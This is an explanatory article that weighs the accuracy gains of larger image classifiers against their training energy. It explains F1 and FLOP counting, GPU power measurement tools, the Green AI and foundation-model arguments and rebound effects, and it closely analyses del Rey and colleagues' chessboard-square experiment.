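# Does Higher Accuracy Justify Higher Training Energy in Image Classifiers?

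## How accuracy and training cost are measured

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as the breed of a dog or whether a square on a chessboard is empty. Almost all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which use layers of arithmetic to turn pixel values into a score for each possible label. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training means finding good values for them from labelled examples. Bigger networks usually have higher accuracy and take more electricity to train. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best accuracy rose from 56% in 2012 to 90.2% in 2021. Over the same years, the arithmetic needed to label one picture grew more than 700-fold, based on figures compiled in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed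 and Hernández-Orallo, 2021).

In *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (2027, online since May 2026), del Rey, Cruz and colleagues examine whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra energy for five network designs. Answering this requires measuring both a classifier's accuracy and its energy use. Both measurements depend on conventions, and carelessly mixing conventions can produce a bigger gap than the one between the two models being compared.

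### Scores for a classifier

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a cat. A model labels 100 images "cat" and is right about 80 of them, so it has missed 20 cats and raised 20 false alarms. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, here 80/100 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the real positives that it found, also 80/100 = 0.80. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80

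Accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly. The model labeled 80 cat images and 880 other images correctly, so its accuracy is 960/1,000 = 0.96. Most of that score comes from the 880 images without a cat, and a model that labeled every image "not cat" would still reach 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall, and it doesn't count those 880 images. It also stays close to the lower of the two values. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 and F1 is 0.18.

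Del Rey and colleagues chose F1 because it accounts for both precision and recall when some classes are much larger than others. The choice probably matters little in their main experiment, because their chessboard dataset has as many occupied squares as empty ones. When two classes are the same size and errors are split equally between them, F1 equals accuracy.

With more than two classes, one can compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, which is called macro-averaged F1. A breed with ten test photographs then counts as much as a breed with a thousand. In the cat example, F1 is 0.80 for the "cat" class and 0.98 for the "no cat" class, so the macro average is 0.89. Accuracy on the same predictions is 0.96, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.78.

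Papers on ImageNet mostly report two versions of accuracy, top-1 and top-5. Top-1 accuracy is accuracy as defined above. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels, so it is never lower than top-1 and is usually much higher. A one-point gain in top-5 accuracy is not equivalent to a one-point gain in F1, and converting one into the other requires the underlying predictions.

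### What happens in training

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the network computes label scores for a small group of images, using the same computation as inference (running a trained model on new images). A loss function then measures how far those scores are from the correct labels and gives the result as one number. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, computing each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as that weight changes. The weight update then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

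A batch is the group of images processed in one training step, and an epoch is one run through the whole training set. The chessboard dataset has 23,807 training images, so an epoch takes 744 steps at a batch size of 32 and 93 steps at a batch size of 256.

A training step takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone, because the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input matrix X by its weight matrix W to get Y = XW. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and computes two products: XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer below. Each product takes as many operations as computing XW.

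The 2:1 ratio of backward to forward operations has exceptions. The research group Epoch AI puts it at 1:1 for the first layer, which has no layer below it, and at 3:1 in networks with small batches and no heavy convolutions. The weight update takes the same number of operations whatever the batch size, so it makes up a larger share of the operations when the batch is small. When Epoch AI counted operations in real networks, its software sometimes overcounted and sometimes undercounted the backward pass. After correcting these errors, it concluded that 2:1 was very likely right for its setup. A training run therefore takes roughly three times the forward operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs.

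Few people now train a classifier from random weights. Most start with a network pretrained on a large general dataset, often ImageNet, and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Del Rey and colleagues did this in two stages. They first replaced the top layers of a pretrained network and trained only the new layers, with all other weights frozen, and then unfroze everything and trained the whole network. In the frozen stage, a training step takes little more computation than one forward pass, rather than three times as much, because the backward pass can stop at the new layers. Their energy figures exclude the pretraining, which others had already done.

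### Counting operations

Researchers usually measure how much arithmetic a network does by counting the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in one forward pass on one image. In most image classifiers, nearly all of these operations occur in convolutional layers. The input to a convolutional layer consists of channels (red, green and blue in a photograph, abstract features deeper in the network). The layer slides small square filters over this input. Each filter computes one value at each position, and these values form one output channel.

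To get one output value from a filter k pixels wide, the layer multiplies k × k × c_in inputs by as many weights and adds up the results, where c_in is the number of input channels. One multiplication with its addition is a multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC. The layer does this for every position in an output of width w and height h, for each of c_out filters, and for each of the B images in a batch. That gives the formula that Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023), in *Accuracy Is Not the Only Metric That Matters*, use:

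MACs = k² × c_in × w × h × c_out × B

For example, a layer with 3 input channels, 16 filters of size 3 × 3 and a 32 × 32 output needs 9 × 3 = 27 MACs for each output value. It has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 output values, so one image takes 442,368 MACs, or 884,736 FLOPs at two FLOPs per MAC.

The same layer has only 432 weights, excluding biases. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that for many layers the forward pass takes about twice as many operations as the layer has parameters. That holds when each weight is used in one multiplication per input. A convolution reuses each weight at every output position, 1,024 times in this example, so its parameter count is a poor guide to the number of operations.

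The number of operations also depends on image size. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the operations without changing the number of weights. Del Rey and colleagues count operations for images of 128 × 128 pixels; at 224 × 224, a common size for ImageNet, the same networks would need about three times as many. Some papers also average predictions over several crops of each image; the 2012 network AlexNet used ten. Desislavov and colleagues note that these papers usually still report the operations for a single pass.

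A network's MAC count is the sum of the counts for its layers. For VGG11, a fairly simple convolutional network, Getzner and colleagues report 7.49 billion MACs in the convolutional layers and 0.12 billion in the fully connected layers.

Papers differ in how they count operations. Hardware makers count a multiply-accumulate (MAC) as two FLOPs, as do Desislavov and colleagues, but many computer vision papers count it as one. At two FLOPs per MAC, AlexNet needs 1.42 billion FLOPs (1.42 GFLOPs) per image and EfficientNet-B1, a much more accurate network from 2019, needs 1.40. At one FLOP per MAC, the figure for EfficientNet-B1 would be 0.70. A table that listed this 0.70 beside AlexNet's 1.42 would make the newer network appear to need half the arithmetic, when the two need almost the same amount.

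FLOPS with a capital S normally means floating-point operations per second, a measure of hardware speed. A graphics processor (GPU) capable of 10 trillion operations per second would need at least 0.14 milliseconds to perform EfficientNet-B1's 1.40 billion operations. Real programs run slower, and Epoch AI measured speeds between 0.3 and 0.75 of the theoretical peak for most architectures. An operation count alone is therefore not enough to determine running time or energy use.

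### The architectures

An architecture is the layout of a network's layers. Ten of them, or families of them, recur in the literature on energy and accuracy:

- VGG-16 (2014) is a plain stack of 16 weight layers with 3 × 3 filters throughout.
- ResNet-50 (2015) has 50 layers and adds shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block, which makes deep networks trainable.
- Xception replaces most ordinary convolutions with depthwise separable ones, a cheaper two-part version.
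- MobileNet applies the same saving to networks small enough for phones.
- NASNet Mobile is a small network built from blocks that an automated search selected.
- EfficientNet is a family (B0, B1 and so on) that increases depth, width and image size together in fixed proportions.
- ViT, the Vision Transformer, cuts the picture into patches and uses attention, a mechanism that weighs each patch against all the others.
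- Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer.
- GcViT alternates attention inside windows with attention to features drawn from the whole picture.
- ConvNeXt (2022) is a convolutional network with several design choices borrowed from transformers.

The saving in Xception and MobileNet follows from the formula above. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels takes 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 MACs per output position. The separable version first filters each channel separately (9 × 64 = 576 MACs), then mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters (64 × 64 = 4,096 MACs). The total is 4,672 MACs, about an eighth of what the ordinary convolution takes.

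Del Rey and colleagues used the first five models in the list. The models' operation counts are 0.20 GFLOPs for MobileNet V2, 0.37 for NASNet Mobile, 2.53 for ResNet-50, 2.96 for Xception and 10.53 for VGG-16. With its original top layers removed, VGG-16 has fewer parameters than ResNet-50 (14.7 million against 26.2 million) but does about four times as much arithmetic.

### Energy and the instruments that measure it

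Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, in watts. Energy is power added up over time. An instrument that takes a power reading P at regular intervals Δt therefore gives

energy ≈ sum of (P × Δt)

in joules, if power is in watts and time in seconds. One kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules. A graphics card that draws 200 watts for half an hour uses 360,000 joules, or 0.1 kWh.

Del Rey and colleagues measured the graphics card's power draw every second with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with Nvidia's drivers. For the computer's main memory, they assumed 0.375 watts per gigabyte in use, which is at most 6 watts for 16 gigabytes. Their training energy is the sum of the two and leaves out the central processor, the fans and the losses in the power supply. They also ran a warm-up job of about ten minutes before each experiment and paused for five minutes between repetitions,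 to keep the card from overheating and slowing down.

Nvidia-smi uses a software library, NVML, to read a power sensor on the card. The figure covers the whole board, including the card's memory. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the tool on more than 70 GPUs and wired a separate meter between the power supply and the card on those they could physically access. Nvidia's documentation lists an accuracy of within 5 watts, but they found an error of roughly 5% in either direction, which is 35 watts on a card drawing 700. For any one card, though, the reading rose almost perfectly linearly with the true power. Comparisons between models on the same card are therefore fairly safe, while a comparison between two cards includes the separate error of each.

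Power sensors can also miss part of a run. On the A100, a common data-centre card, the sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran a test load that switched between high and low power every few dozen milliseconds, the error in their energy figures had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the load, reduced it to below 5%. On the RTX 3090, which del Rey and colleagues used in their server, one reading a second misses very little, because under most drivers the default reading averages the whole of the past second.

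Nvidia-smi also reports GPU usage, which is the share of time in which the processor is doing any work at all. People easily mistake it for a measure of how heavily the processor is loaded, but a card can show 100% with most of its cores idle.

CodeCarbon, a widely used software tracker, covers more of the machine. It reads the GPU's power from NVML and the CPU's from a counter that Intel builds into its chips, and it estimates memory at 3 watts per 8 gigabytes, the same rate as in del Rey's study. It omits storage, network, peripherals, cooling and power-supply losses. Because it measures the machine's power rather than one program's, its total also includes other jobs running at the same time, as Getzner and colleagues warn.

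How much energy software trackers miss depends on the machine. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) ran inference with 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation, using a camera to record the display of a cheap energy meter. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low. For training, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports that CodeCarbon's estimates were 80–102% of the metered energy in five comparisons, although the meter behind the 102% figure took only one reading during the run. Other trackers are less predictable. Carbontracker's estimates were 64–85% of the metered energy in the same five comparisons, but in *Towards an Energy Consumption Index for Deep Learning Models* (2025) they were well above the hardware meter's readings for most networks, while CodeCarbon's were again below them.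 Estimates based on thermal design power (TDP), the power a chip's cooling is designed to handle, involve no power measurement.

A wall meter, plugged in between the socket and the computer, measures all the electricity the computer draws, including power-supply losses and fans. It cannot separate the training job from the rest of the machine, and it leaves out the room's air conditioning. Fischer notes that such meters cost less than 10 euros but are of little use in a computing cluster, where metered power strips would have to replace them.

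The choice of instrument can change which model appears to use less energy. If a tracker reads 25% low for every model, the ratio between two models stays the same, and the measured difference in kilowatt-hours shrinks by a quarter. Omitting a constant load distorts the comparison more, because slower training draws that load for longer. For example, one network might train for an hour at 250 watts on the GPU and another for two hours at 125 watts, while the rest of the computer draws a steady 80 watts. The GPU's sensor would measure 0.25 kWh for both. A meter at the wall would measure 0.33 kWh for the first and 0.41 kWh for the second, which is about a quarter more.

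## Three answers to whether the extra accuracy is worth it

People who agree on the accuracy and energy measurements can still disagree about which network to train. Some researchers think the last points of accuracy seldom justify the electricity needed to gain them. Others think large models are worth the energy, chiefly because many people can reuse them. A third group says no one can answer the question without knowing a model's hardware, training settings and purpose.

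### Small gains seldom justify the energy

The standard statement of this view is *Green AI*, by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019). They call research "Red AI" if it gets better results by using massive computing power. "Green AI" is research that gets new results without more computation, and ideally with less. Researchers still widely cite that definition, according to a 2025 systematic review whose main title is also *Green AI*.

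Their argument starts from a formula for the cost of a result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the amount of resources needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of training runs that developers make while trying out settings. The formula leaves out the number of epochs, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Because the terms are multiplied, a larger network uses more energy in every trial run as well as in the final one. If it needs 35% more energy per image and its developers train it 100 times, the extra energy would be enough for 35 full runs of the smaller network.

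Additional computation yields smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues describe the relation between performance and model size as logarithmic at best, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size again. If ten times the computation adds 3 points of accuracy, adding 6 points takes a hundred times the computation. In their image classification example, ResNeXt, a later variant of ResNet, takes almost 35% more operations per image than ResNet and raises top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by 0.5 points. Returns from more data also diminish. When researchers at Facebook pretrained a classifier on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images, its accuracy rose linearly while the number of images rose exponentially.

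Schwartz and colleagues ask only that reviewers treat efficiency as a criterion alongside accuracy and that papers report the computation behind each result. They don't say how much computation a gain in accuracy is worth, and nothing above proves that half a point is worth less than 35% more arithmetic. In their sample of 60 papers from three AI conferences, 75% of those from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, claimed better accuracy as their main contribution. Only 20% argued for a new efficiency result, so a researcher who matched the best existing score with a tenth of the computation could expect little credit.

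Schwartz and colleagues also worry about who gets to do research, which would be a concern even if all electricity were carbon-free. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and in one project researchers at Google trained more than 12,800 networks to find a good architecture. Few universities can afford computation on that scale, and students in poorer countries have even less access to it. Schwartz and colleagues want "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a paper that a top conference would accept.

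"Green AI" says that computationally intensive research has taught the field a great deal and should not stop. It says that larger models still bring gains, though at a falling rate, and that Green AI should be an option rather than a requirement.

Gowda, Hao and colleagues (2023) make the same argument with electricity figures in *Watt for What*. For image classification, they trained models ranging from VGG-16 and MobileNet to ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt on 10% of ImageNet, using one Nvidia RTX A6000 card with 48 gigabytes of memory and a batch size of 32. They took the other settings from each model's original paper and tracked electricity with CodeCarbon. In their plots over time, accuracy rises roughly linearly while the electricity used for training grows exponentially.

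Training every model in full would have been expensive, so Gowda and colleagues looked for a way to estimate electricity use from shorter runs. They trained six networks for 20 epochs on between 1% and 100% of the data and found that electricity use grew almost in proportion to both the number of epochs and the amount of data. One can therefore estimate the electricity needed for a full run by measuring a short one and scaling up the result.

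Some of their starkest comparisons come from related tasks, where they also counted the energy used in pretraining. On Kinetics-400, a benchmark for recognising actions in video clips, a network called UniFormerV2 scored 83.4% using about 1,470 kWh. A version pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, scored 84.4% using about 7,630 kWh, so the extra percentage point took more than 6,000 kWh. On Cityscapes, where a model must label every pixel of a street scene, a system built on a large vision transformer used about 26 times as much electricity as one built on ResNet-50 but scored slightly lower (81.6 against 82.2).

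The trend over time is weaker evidence than these pairs. Models from different years differ in design, pretraining data and training recipe as well as size, so the curve cannot isolate the effect of size. Gains in accuracy also get harder as accuracy rises, which a straight line in accuracy hides. Moving from 30% to 40% removes one-seventh of the errors, while moving from 80% to 90% removes half. Gowda and colleagues acknowledge that later gains are harder and account for this in their proposed combined score.

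Sometimes a fairly small model is also the most accurate, so there is no trade-off to weigh. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026) recommends EfficientNet-B0 and B1 where computing resources are tight, because they had the highest accuracy at moderate energy consumption. Del Rey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on their chessboard task, where they judged the gain in F1 from the energy-intensive networks negligible.

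### Larger models are worth their cost

One argument for large models is that a small gain in accuracy can greatly reduce errors. A classifier that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy makes half as many mistakes, and where mistakes have serious consequences, that can matter more than any earlier gain.

A broader argument rests on reuse. Developers train a foundation model, a large network, once on very broad data, and others then adapt it to many tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for building one in vision. Its largest network has 7 billion parameters, over 250 times as many as the ResNet-50 in del Rey's study. It was trained by self-supervised learning, using raw images without human labels. Users can leave this network frozen and train only a small addition for their own task. Several additions can share one forward pass, so a device that has to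 classify a scene, outline its objects and estimate their distance needs to run the large network only once.

One training run of the largest DINOv3 model took about 47 MWh, and the whole project emitted about 2,600 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Anyone who downloads the trained weights avoids repeating that training run. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on the previous model, reports 22,000 GPU-hours for one pretraining run and 1,000 for one fine-tuning run on ImageNet, so a user who starts from the released weights avoids about 96% of the combined computation.

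Critics of large models have found the same thing. Gowda and colleagues measured two other self-supervised methods, BEiT and MAE, and found that pretraining took over 90% of the training electricity. They called the resulting features extremely valuable but worried that few institutions could afford to produce them. Schwartz and colleagues had already called the public release of pretrained models a "green success".

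One pretraining run accounts for only a small part of the energy used to develop such a model. A single DINOv2 pretraining run emitted 3.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while the whole project emitted between 500 and 1,000 tonnes, as much as 135 to 270 such runs. This multiple corresponds to H in Schwartz's formula. Anyone who justifies the training energy by reuse should divide the whole project's total, including failed experiments, among the later users.

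Reuse does happen in practice. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) describes a classifier that keeps a DINOv3 network of 86 million parameters frozen and trains only a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on the underwater pictures.

Siméoni and colleagues distilled that 86-million-parameter network from the 7-billion-parameter one, meaning they trained it to reproduce the larger network's outputs. They made several sizes of ViT and ConvNeXt this way, and ViT-L came close to the original on a variety of tasks. This complicates the case for small models, since some are accurate because somebody trained a large model first, and energy figures for the small model usually leave out that earlier training. Even MobileNet V2 in del Rey's experiment benefited from earlier pretraining, though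 on a far smaller scale.

Supporters of scale also argue that large models keep improving with more data after small ones level off. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes earlier research that found this pattern in vision transformers, and that performance often follows a power law in model size, data and computation. In a simple power law, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction is one fifth and the error rate starts at 20%, three successive tenfold increases reduce it to 16%, then 12.8%, then about 10.2%.

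Schwartz and colleagues would point out that each step in this example takes ten times the training energy of the one before and gains fewer points of accuracy. A defender of scale would reply that each step removes a fifth of the remaining errors. Both descriptions fit the same curve, and no one can determine where to stop from the curve alone.

Large models also need enough data to benefit from their size. The research on vision transformers found that data was still the limiting factor even with a billion images. Early versions depended on JFT, a private Google dataset of 300 million labelled images, and Siméoni and colleagues note that other researchers needed substantial effort to match them without it. On a small task like the chessboard one, a large network has little chance to outperform a smaller one.

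DINOv3's gains from scale are mostly outside classification, in dense tasks, where a model has to describe each part of a picture, for example to outline objects or estimate depth. With its large network frozen, DINOv3 reached state-of-the-art results in detecting objects and labelling every pixel, ahead of specialised systems that had been fine-tuned. These results required more than size, because the dense features had been getting worse in long training runs with networks above about 300 million parameters. Siméoni and colleagues had to invent a correction, which they call Gram anchoring, before a larger model was worth training.

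Accuracy on ImageNet itself has reportedly plateaued in recent years. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record 89.3% for linear probing, a test in which only the final layer is trained and the rest of the network stays frozen. That is slightly below the best ImageNet accuracy of 2021. The two figures come from different tests, but neither suggests that much larger models are still adding many points. The case for scale is therefore strong for someone who needs one network for many purposes, but much weaker for someone who wants to sort one kind of picture into a few classes.

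### The answer depends on hardware, settings and use

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that no single measure is enough to call one model more efficient than another. Parameter count, operation count and speed can rank models differently, although researchers commonly report one and assume that it tracks the others. The Universal Transformer applies the same weights at every layer, so it has few parameters but does a lot of arithmetic with them. The Switch Transformer has an enormous number of parameters but uses only a few of them for each input. The Universal Transformer therefore looks more efficient by parameter count, and the Switch Transformer looks more efficient by operation count.

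The same problem arises within a single design. When Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small ViT, either by adding layers or by widening the existing ones, which version looked better depended on the cost measure. Operation count also doesn't reliably predict training energy. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, ConvNeXt-Tiny used about three times the training energy of one ViT with almost the same operation count.

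Which measure of efficiency matters most depends on what the model is for. Inference speed matters most in a device with a small embedded chip, while training energy is important for a recommendation system that its owners retrain constantly. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference accounts for 80–90% of machine learning work. If a company trains a classifier once and then runs it on billions of pictures, a fivefold difference in training energy may barely change the total, and a small difference in energy per picture may determine which model uses less energy overall.

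Dehghani and colleagues also object to the common argument that method A performs almost as well as method B for a fraction of the training energy. B's developers may have tuned it for the highest final score without considering energy. If they retuned it to train quickly, it might reach A's score using less energy than A. They give the example of a large ResNet trained on JFT, which improved quickly and then levelled off on a short schedule, but improved more slowly and ended significantly higher on a long one. Each architecture therefore has a curve of accuracy against training energy, and comparing one point from each curve doesn't show which curve is better.

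This matters for the case for small models because Del Rey and colleagues trained their five networks with the same hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training starts. Their results show how much energy each network used with those settings, but not the least energy VGG-16 would need to match MobileNet V2's score, which might be well below what it used. Shared settings can also put the small network at a disadvantage. According to Dehghani and colleagues, MobileNet and EfficientNet work well almost only with one particular rule for updating the weights.

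Del Rey and colleagues conclude that energy efficiency also depends on the combination of model and machine. Their server had a more powerful graphics card than their desktop, yet every network except VGG-16 used more energy on the server. They think the smaller networks left much of the server's card idle while it continued to draw power. They advise using a desktop for light, frequent training and a server for heavy work, since many users can also share a server.

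Software settings can affect training energy as much as the choice of network. In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT on ImageNet and measured the whole server's power use with a physical meter. Lower-precision arithmetic, compiled code and a faster attention routine together quadrupled the number of images processed per joule, which cut the energy per image by 75%. Del Rey and colleagues cut energy use by about 80% by replacing VGG-16 with MobileNet V2. A team that has never adjusted its software might therefore save nearly as much that way as by switching to a smaller network. However, López-Rauhut and colleagues warn that some of these settings may change how long a model needs to reach a given accuracy, which images per joule doesn't measure.

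Emissions also depend on when and where a model is trained. In *Efficiency is Not Enough*, Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023) combined the recorded training energy of 423,624 small convolutional networks with five-minute data on the Danish power grid. The expected emissions from the same training varied drastically with the hour and the season.

On both of del Rey's machines, MobileNet V2 used the least energy and VGG-16 the most, and only the networks between them changed places. The choice of architecture accounted for about 85% of the variation in energy per image, the machine for about 8%, and the interaction between the two for most of the rest. With only two machines and five networks compared, these shares could differ elsewhere. But when two networks differ in energy use as much as MobileNet V2 and VGG-16, a buyer can probably tell which will use less without knowing the card.

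### Whether cheaper training lowers total energy use

Wright and colleagues argue that even if the small network uses less energy and is almost as accurate, choosing it may not lower total energy use, because people do more of something when it takes less energy. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox in the extreme case where total use rises.

In an example from Wright and colleagues that many developers would recognise, someone improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two, in half the time. Each run now takes a quarter of the GPU-hours. The developer then trains for longer, on more data and with many more combinations of settings, and the project ends up using more energy than it would have with the inefficient model. In Schwartz's formula, E has fallen and D and H have risen. If each run uses 80% less energy, running five times as many cancels the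 saving.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency alone cannot contain the energy demand of reasoning models, because that demand has no upper bound. The problem is milder for image classifiers, which usually do a fixed amount of computation per image, although nothing limits the number of images or training runs.

The best reply is that rebounds vary in size, and a partial rebound still leaves a saving. A developer who cuts the energy per run by 80% and then makes twice as many runs still uses 60% less energy than before. Wright and colleagues cite reports of rebound effects at several large companies, but their developer is hypothetical, and they don't estimate how often training a smaller classifier leads to higher total use. They also accept that efficiency has kept energy use in data centres from rising as fast as computation, though they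 doubt this will last, because hardware efficiency is now improving more slowly.

López-Rauhut and colleagues compared different patterns of use over six years and found that environmental impact depends heavily on how the workload grows. Software updates alone could reduce the impact of a local server, or allow much more work for the same impact. Increasing the workload to fill each new machine could increase the impact dramatically, while the savings from more efficient hardware were moderate by comparison. Because a laboratory can decide how many runs to make, the rebound effect is a good reason to limit total use, but it does little to justify training the network that uses more energy.

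The purpose of the extra runs also matters. If cheaper training lets a small university try twenty ideas instead of four, Schwartz and colleagues have achieved one of their aims even if the electricity bill stays the same. So although the rebound objection is strong against the claim that small models will cut emissions, it does little to weaken the claim that they open research to more people.

We can't tell from figures for the whole field how large the rebound is. Wright and colleagues note that researchers have forecast either that the carbon footprint of training will level off and shrink or that it will keep rising exponentially, depending on what they count. Two published estimates of the emissions from developing one model, the Evolved Transformer, were 284 and 3.2 tonnes.

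### Where the three answers part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The case for small models depends on a larger network being only slightly more accurate on the task in question. Supporters of scale need the gain to be substantial, or need enough other users to share the pretrained model that the energy used in pretraining, including earlier experiments, is spread among them. The argument from hardware and settings would be much weaker if operation counts predicted energy well and networks ranked in the same order on every card, since a buyer could then look up one energy figure for each model. Judging the rebound objection requires knowing how many more runs people make when each run uses less energy.

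Better measurements would not settle other disagreements. A one-point gain can be worth almost nothing or a great deal depending on the task, since a misread chess square does little harm and a missed tumour may lead to a death. Schwartz and colleagues care about who can afford to take part in research, but someone who cares only about emissions could reasonably give that no weight. People also differ on whose energy to count. A user of DINOv3 may count only the small classifier trained on top of it, while a critic of large models would add a share of the 2,600 tonnes. Anyone who combines accuracy and energy in a single score has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a point of accuracy is worth.

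## How much F1 the extra energy buys

Del Rey and colleagues trained five networks of different sizes, with 30 runs planned for each network on each machine. They concluded that larger networks gained negligible F1, which is fair for their results on chessboard squares, where the smallest network already scored 0.97. Small networks fall further behind on some harder tasks. Several other studies have flaws that make their accuracy figures hard to use.

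### The chessboard experiment

The dataset has 34,010 colour pictures of single chessboard squares, half occupied and half empty. Each picture is 50 × 50 pixels. Some come from computer-rendered boards, and the rest come from a public collection and from photographs the researchers took at local tournaments. They threw out photographs in which a hand covered much of the board and checked by eye every square their software had cropped. The pictures are therefore probably cleaner than those from a camera above a live game.

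Del Rey and colleagues held back 30% of the pictures, or 10,203 squares, for testing and none for tuning, because they did no tuning. All five networks started from pretrained weights and trained with the same hyperparameters. The researchers discarded failed runs and outliers. They also excluded one of the three machines from this comparison because its graphics card, with only 2 gigabytes of memory, could train just two of the networks. The table pools the scores from the other two machines, since the choice of machine had no significant effect on F1.

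| Network | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Standard deviation of F1 | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 10.53 |
| Xception | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.168 | 2.53 |
| NASNet Mobile | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.20 |

On the desktop, MobileNet V2 used 80.68% less GPU and memory energy than VGG-16 per image processed in training, and Del Rey and colleagues report that its F1 was 0.01 lower. An earlier version of the study, *How to use model architecture and training environment* (Del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023), also gives figures for the server, where VGG-16 used 0.39 joules per image and MobileNet V2 used 0.14, about 64% less.

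These are small amounts of electricity. A difference of 0.25 joules per image comes to about 6,000 joules for one pass through the training set. Over 100 epochs it would be 0.17 kWh, which a one-kilowatt heater uses in ten minutes. The saving matters more to someone who trains hundreds of classifiers or trains on millions of images.

The researchers divided energy by the number of images because some networks trained for much longer than others. The 80% saving is therefore per image, and the saving over a complete training run may differ. If MobileNet V2 needed twice as many epochs as VGG-16 to reach its final score, for example, the saving on the complete run would be about 61%.

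### The size of the loss

MobileNet V2's mean F1 was 0.97, so no other network could improve on it by more than 0.03, a limit researchers call a ceiling effect. An experiment on such a task can show that a small network is good enough for it, but not how much a large network would gain on tasks where small ones score poorly. Del Rey and colleagues also used two harder datasets, one with 101 kinds of object and the other with 120 breeds of dog. However, they trained only Inception V3 on them, to study energy estimation, so those runs can't show whether a larger network would have scored higher.

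The gap looks larger when counted in errors. F1 is close to accuracy on this balanced dataset, so MobileNet V2's mean of 0.97 corresponds to about 306 wrong answers on the test squares, three times the roughly 102 for VGG-16's mean of 0.99.

Rounding affects that ratio a lot. The two means in the table differ by 0.02, but the paper's text gives the drop as 0.01. The earlier version gives a drop of 0.0134 between the two networks on the desktop. If the average drop across both machines was also 0.0134, the rounded means are possible only if MobileNet V2's error rate was between 2.5% and 2.8% and VGG-16's was between 1.2% and 1.5%. In that case, MobileNet V2 makes about twice as many mistakes as VGG-16, rather than three times as many.

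A program that follows a chess game has to read all 64 squares. If errors were independent, it would read 43% of boards without a mistake when it misread 1.3% of squares, and 17% when it misread 2.7%. Real errors probably cluster, since poor light or an awkward camera angle affects many squares at once, so both shares would be higher. The program could also catch many errors by rejecting positions that no legal move could have produced. Whether the loss is negligible therefore depends on the rest of the system, even for a task this simple.

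Statistical tests can't settle that question. Del Rey and colleagues found significant differences in F1 between all five networks, which is unsurprising with so many runs and standard deviations as low as 0.001. Their statistical model predicted F1 from GFLOPs, but each network has its own GFLOPs value, so the model can't separate the effect of more arithmetic from the effects of other differences between the designs. F1 also doesn't rise steadily with GFLOPs, since ResNet-50 needs more than six times the arithmetic of NASNet Mobile but scored much lower.

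### Variation between runs

ResNet-50's mean F1 of 0.83 understates what the network can do. Its median was 0.93, so at least half of its runs scored about 0.93 or more, and the lower half must have averaged about 0.73 or less. A network that labeled every square as occupied would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Some of the runs probably failed in roughly this way.

The shared hyperparameters are the most likely cause. A learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, can suit four networks and still be too high for a fifth. Most developers seeing such scattered scores would change the settings and train again. In the server results from the earlier version, ResNet-50's median was 0.96, only about 3% below VGG-16's. The low mean is therefore evidence of unstable training and doesn't show that extra energy made the classifier worse.

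The other networks may also vary more than the table shows. Del Rey and colleagues fixed the seeds of their random number generators, which normally determine the starting weights of the new layers and the order of the training images. If every run used the same seeds, the remaining variation came from smaller sources, such as the order in which the graphics card adds numbers. Someone who trains VGG-16 with a different seed each time might get a standard deviation well above 0.001.

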